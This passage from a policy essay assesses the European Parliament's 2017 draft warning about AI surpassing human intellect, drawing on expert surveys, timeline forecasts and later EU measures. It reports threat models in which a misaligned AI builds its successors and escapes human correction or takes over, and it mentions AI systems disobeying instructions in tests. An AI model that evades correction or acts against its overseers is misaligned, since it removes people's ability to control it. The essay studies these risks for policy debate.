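Nevejans came closest to arguing against alarming language when she discussed Western fear of robots. Europeans grew up with the Golem and Romantic tales of creators who lose control of their creations, whereas post-war Japan had Astro Boy, a friendly manga robot. She worried that the term "smart robot" in a European law would stir up this fear and hold back the industry, so she recommended "autonomous robot" instead. She did not extend this reasoning to a recital about the survival of the species, though it could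 apply there too.

She discussed recital I and supported it. She wrote that the fear of artificial creations now had a basis in reality, and that public warnings by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had revived it "not without justification". She described AI surpassing human intellect as a danger, and thought the need to keep control over it "worth reiterating". She did not comment on Delvaux's "few decades" or on the recital's words about survival, but she did cite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned that highly capable robots could lead to human extinction. The recital had left open how to prepare, and she proposed that the planned European agency could identify the fields of research that might endanger humanity, and that legislators could regulate them without banning them.

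Nevejans was more worried than Delvaux about self-aware machines. She thought the draft understated the risk that conscious robots could become stronger, faster and more intelligent than people and eventually displace them. She wanted strict regulation of any research that might make a robot conscious. This argument is weaker than her point about control, since a machine that nobody can stop is dangerous whether or not it is conscious, and consciousness alone would not make a machine powerful.

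A survey of AI researchers, open on the day Delvaux dated her draft, gives the critics better support. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system with badly chosen goals could pursue them in ways its makers never wanted. Only 11% said this was not a real problem, and 70% thought it at least moderately important, but 63% considered it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field. A critic of the draft warning could likewise accept that the danger was real but hold that a parliament had more urgent subjects in 2017.

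Half of the respondents also thought it unlikely that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once machines could do AI research themselves. If progress is gradual, legislators have time to react when the danger becomes clearer. The Parliament's advisers were concentrating on nearer problems. In June 2016 its Scientific Foresight Unit published a study of intelligent, connected machines that drew attention to risks involving jobs, privacy, safety and liability, according to EPRS (2017), the Parliament's research service.

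### The case for the warning

Delvaux wrote that AI "could" surpass human intellect, and that the danger would arise "if not prepared for". She did not predict a catastrophe. Such a warning is reasonable even if the bad outcome is unlikely, as long as the chance is more than negligible and preparation might reduce it.

By that standard, the researchers' answers in 2016 support her. They gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also found that 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. This is consistent with the low value respondents placed on working on Russell's problem, because that question compared it with other problems in the field, not with society's existing efforts.

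However, the conditional wording makes the warning's claim about danger very hard to prove wrong. If AI surpasses people and no disaster follows, a defender can always say that the preparations worked. Critics can add that a legislature could list any number of conceivable disasters in this way. Whether this one deserved a place in the resolution depends on how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether people could control it.

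### Timing: was "a few decades" reasonable?

The 2016 survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) responded. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave a 10% chance of this happening within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

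Delvaux's date was within the range of informed opinion. Forty-five years is at the outer edge of "a few decades", but she wrote about what could happen, and the respondents put the chance of reaching their milestone within three decades at between 10% and 50%. That milestone was also more demanding than hers, since "every task" includes physical work and her recital concerned only intellectual capacity.

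Other surveys gave broadly similar dates. An earlier poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), gave somewhat sooner dates, and its respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached human level. Many of them had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, so they may have been unusually optimistic. Walsh therefore also surveyed AI and robotics experts who did not specialise in artificial general intelligence, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and the later rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) show how opinion changed.

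| Survey | Year asked | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 (AI experts), 2065 (roboticists) |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | every or almost every task | 2060 |
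| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 |

The roboticists' median was four years later than the AI experts', so people who built robots did not regard superhuman AI as a fantasy. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. The date forecast in 2023 is 31 years after Delvaux's draft, which is consistent with "a few decades".

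These dates are imprecise because the answers varied with the wording of the question and with who was asked. In 2016, the researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task within 45 years, but a separate group gave 122 years when asked a nearly equivalent question, when machines could take over every occupation. On the first question, respondents who had studied in Asia gave 30 years, and those who had studied in North America gave 74. The surveys show that Delvaux's forecast was respectable, but they don't prove it right.

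Recent progress is better evidence, and it suggests that most forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

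The shortest forecasts now put superhuman AI months away. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new dates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone more closely matches Delvaux's words about surpassing human intellect.

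Their main evidence is an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It estimated that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at roughly 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the additional 0.9 is roughly 0.7, AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecasting model.

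This evidence has limits. It comes from one company, and METR removed from the public version the details that supported its view that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable answers, unlike much intellectual work. The forecasters warned that their modelling might contain errors, and they had changed their dates before. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

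If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will surpass human experts about a dozen years after Delvaux's draft, and "a few decades" was too cautious. If the project's forecast is 20 years too early, hers will still have been about right. The Parliament's phrase "in the long-term" now looks less accurate. In the same resolution, members asked for a law on questions foreseeable within 10 to 15 years, which means by 2027 to 2032. The AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI within that period.

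### Control and survival

Even if AI surpassed human intellect early, that alone would not prove Delvaux right about the danger, because the AI might still do what people want. That depends on alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that match their makers' intentions, and on whether people can detect and correct failures.

Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They worry that a company might use a misaligned one to build its successors, so that a fault people had failed to correct would help shape more powerful systems. They therefore call for a pause in frontier development, or at least a much slower pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in the round-up *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and also wants a pause. The round-up also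 includes a section on the many sceptics.

These judgements come from people who have studied the problem closely, most of whom also want governments or companies to act on it. Researchers in a broader sample are less certain. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question, but 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting. Even so, the survey answers are hard to reconcile with the view that the draft warning was science fiction.

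The last part of the warning, about survival, requires more than a loss of control. People might fail to correct an AI system and still be able to shut it down, or the damage might be serious but limited. To endanger the species, the system would have to take deadly action on a very large scale and defeat every attempt to stop it. An AI system's disobeying its instructions in a test is evidence that its developers' control is imperfect. It is only weak evidence about whether people could still stop the system outside the test, and weaker evidence about human survival. However, if people waited for direct proof of a threat to survival, it would be too late to prepare.

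Delvaux's hedges allowed for much of this uncertainty. Her warning was justified as a reason to prepare, given what researchers thought in 2016, and the case for preparing is stronger now. She did not predict that people will lose control or die out, which would have gone beyond the evidence.

### What EU institutions said later

The Commission's first response did not address whether the warning was justified. One of its officials told a seminar at the Parliament that the legal affairs committee's report had come "at the right time", according to the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017). On 16 May 2017 the Commission published a paper of planned measures in response to the resolution. According to the National Law Review, these measures concerned product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research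 funding.

In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, expressed a concern much closer to Delvaux's, though she was not speaking for the Parliament. In her State of the Union speech, she told the Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, repeating a statement that AI researchers and company heads had signed that spring.

The Parliament came closest to the subject in the AI Act of 2024, which it adopted jointly with the Council. Recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control" among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Like the 2017 warning, this is only a recital, but the Act also requires developers of these models to assess and reduce serious risks. The 2025 code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those obligations, includes loss of control among the risks that developers should examine.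 European law now provides for some of the preparation that Delvaux called for, although neither the recital nor the code contains her forecast about human intellect.

In 2026, members of the Parliament often discussed advanced AI, but mostly raised concerns other than its surpassing human intellect. In a debate on 19 May, the main political groups worried that Europe depended on foreign companies for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. A June letter to the Parliament's leadership, *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), asked for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. It mentioned artificial superintelligence, but as something great powers were competing for. The letter does not express the Parliament's position.

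PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a meeting in Brussels at which Stuart Russell told some members of the Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Its headline could mislead in the same way as some reports from 2017, because the views it describes are those of individual members.

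The Commission has also begun to discuss the pace of AI development. In a September 2026 speech, von der Leyen promised to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). She also promised further work on evaluating models and on early warning. She said that Europe did not need to develop the leading models itself to benefit from them. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called this a major shift from 2025, when she had emphasised European AI as a condition of independence.

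When the Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October, several members compared the potential risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Members broadly agreed on the need for international cooperation, including with China, but disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI in Europe. It is unclear whether Voss or Kallas, who tried to shorten or delete the draft warning in 2016, has since changed position. Liability was also still in dispute, with the Commission defending its withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive that some members wanted to revive.

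Three weeks later, on 12 November, the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in European institutions and democracy by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with consequences for global security and society. This demand is stronger than anything in the 2017 resolution, but The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) does not suggest that they based it on the prospect of AI surpassing human intellect. They asked for human oversight of AI used in EU institutions, where they did not want AI to replace political responsibility.
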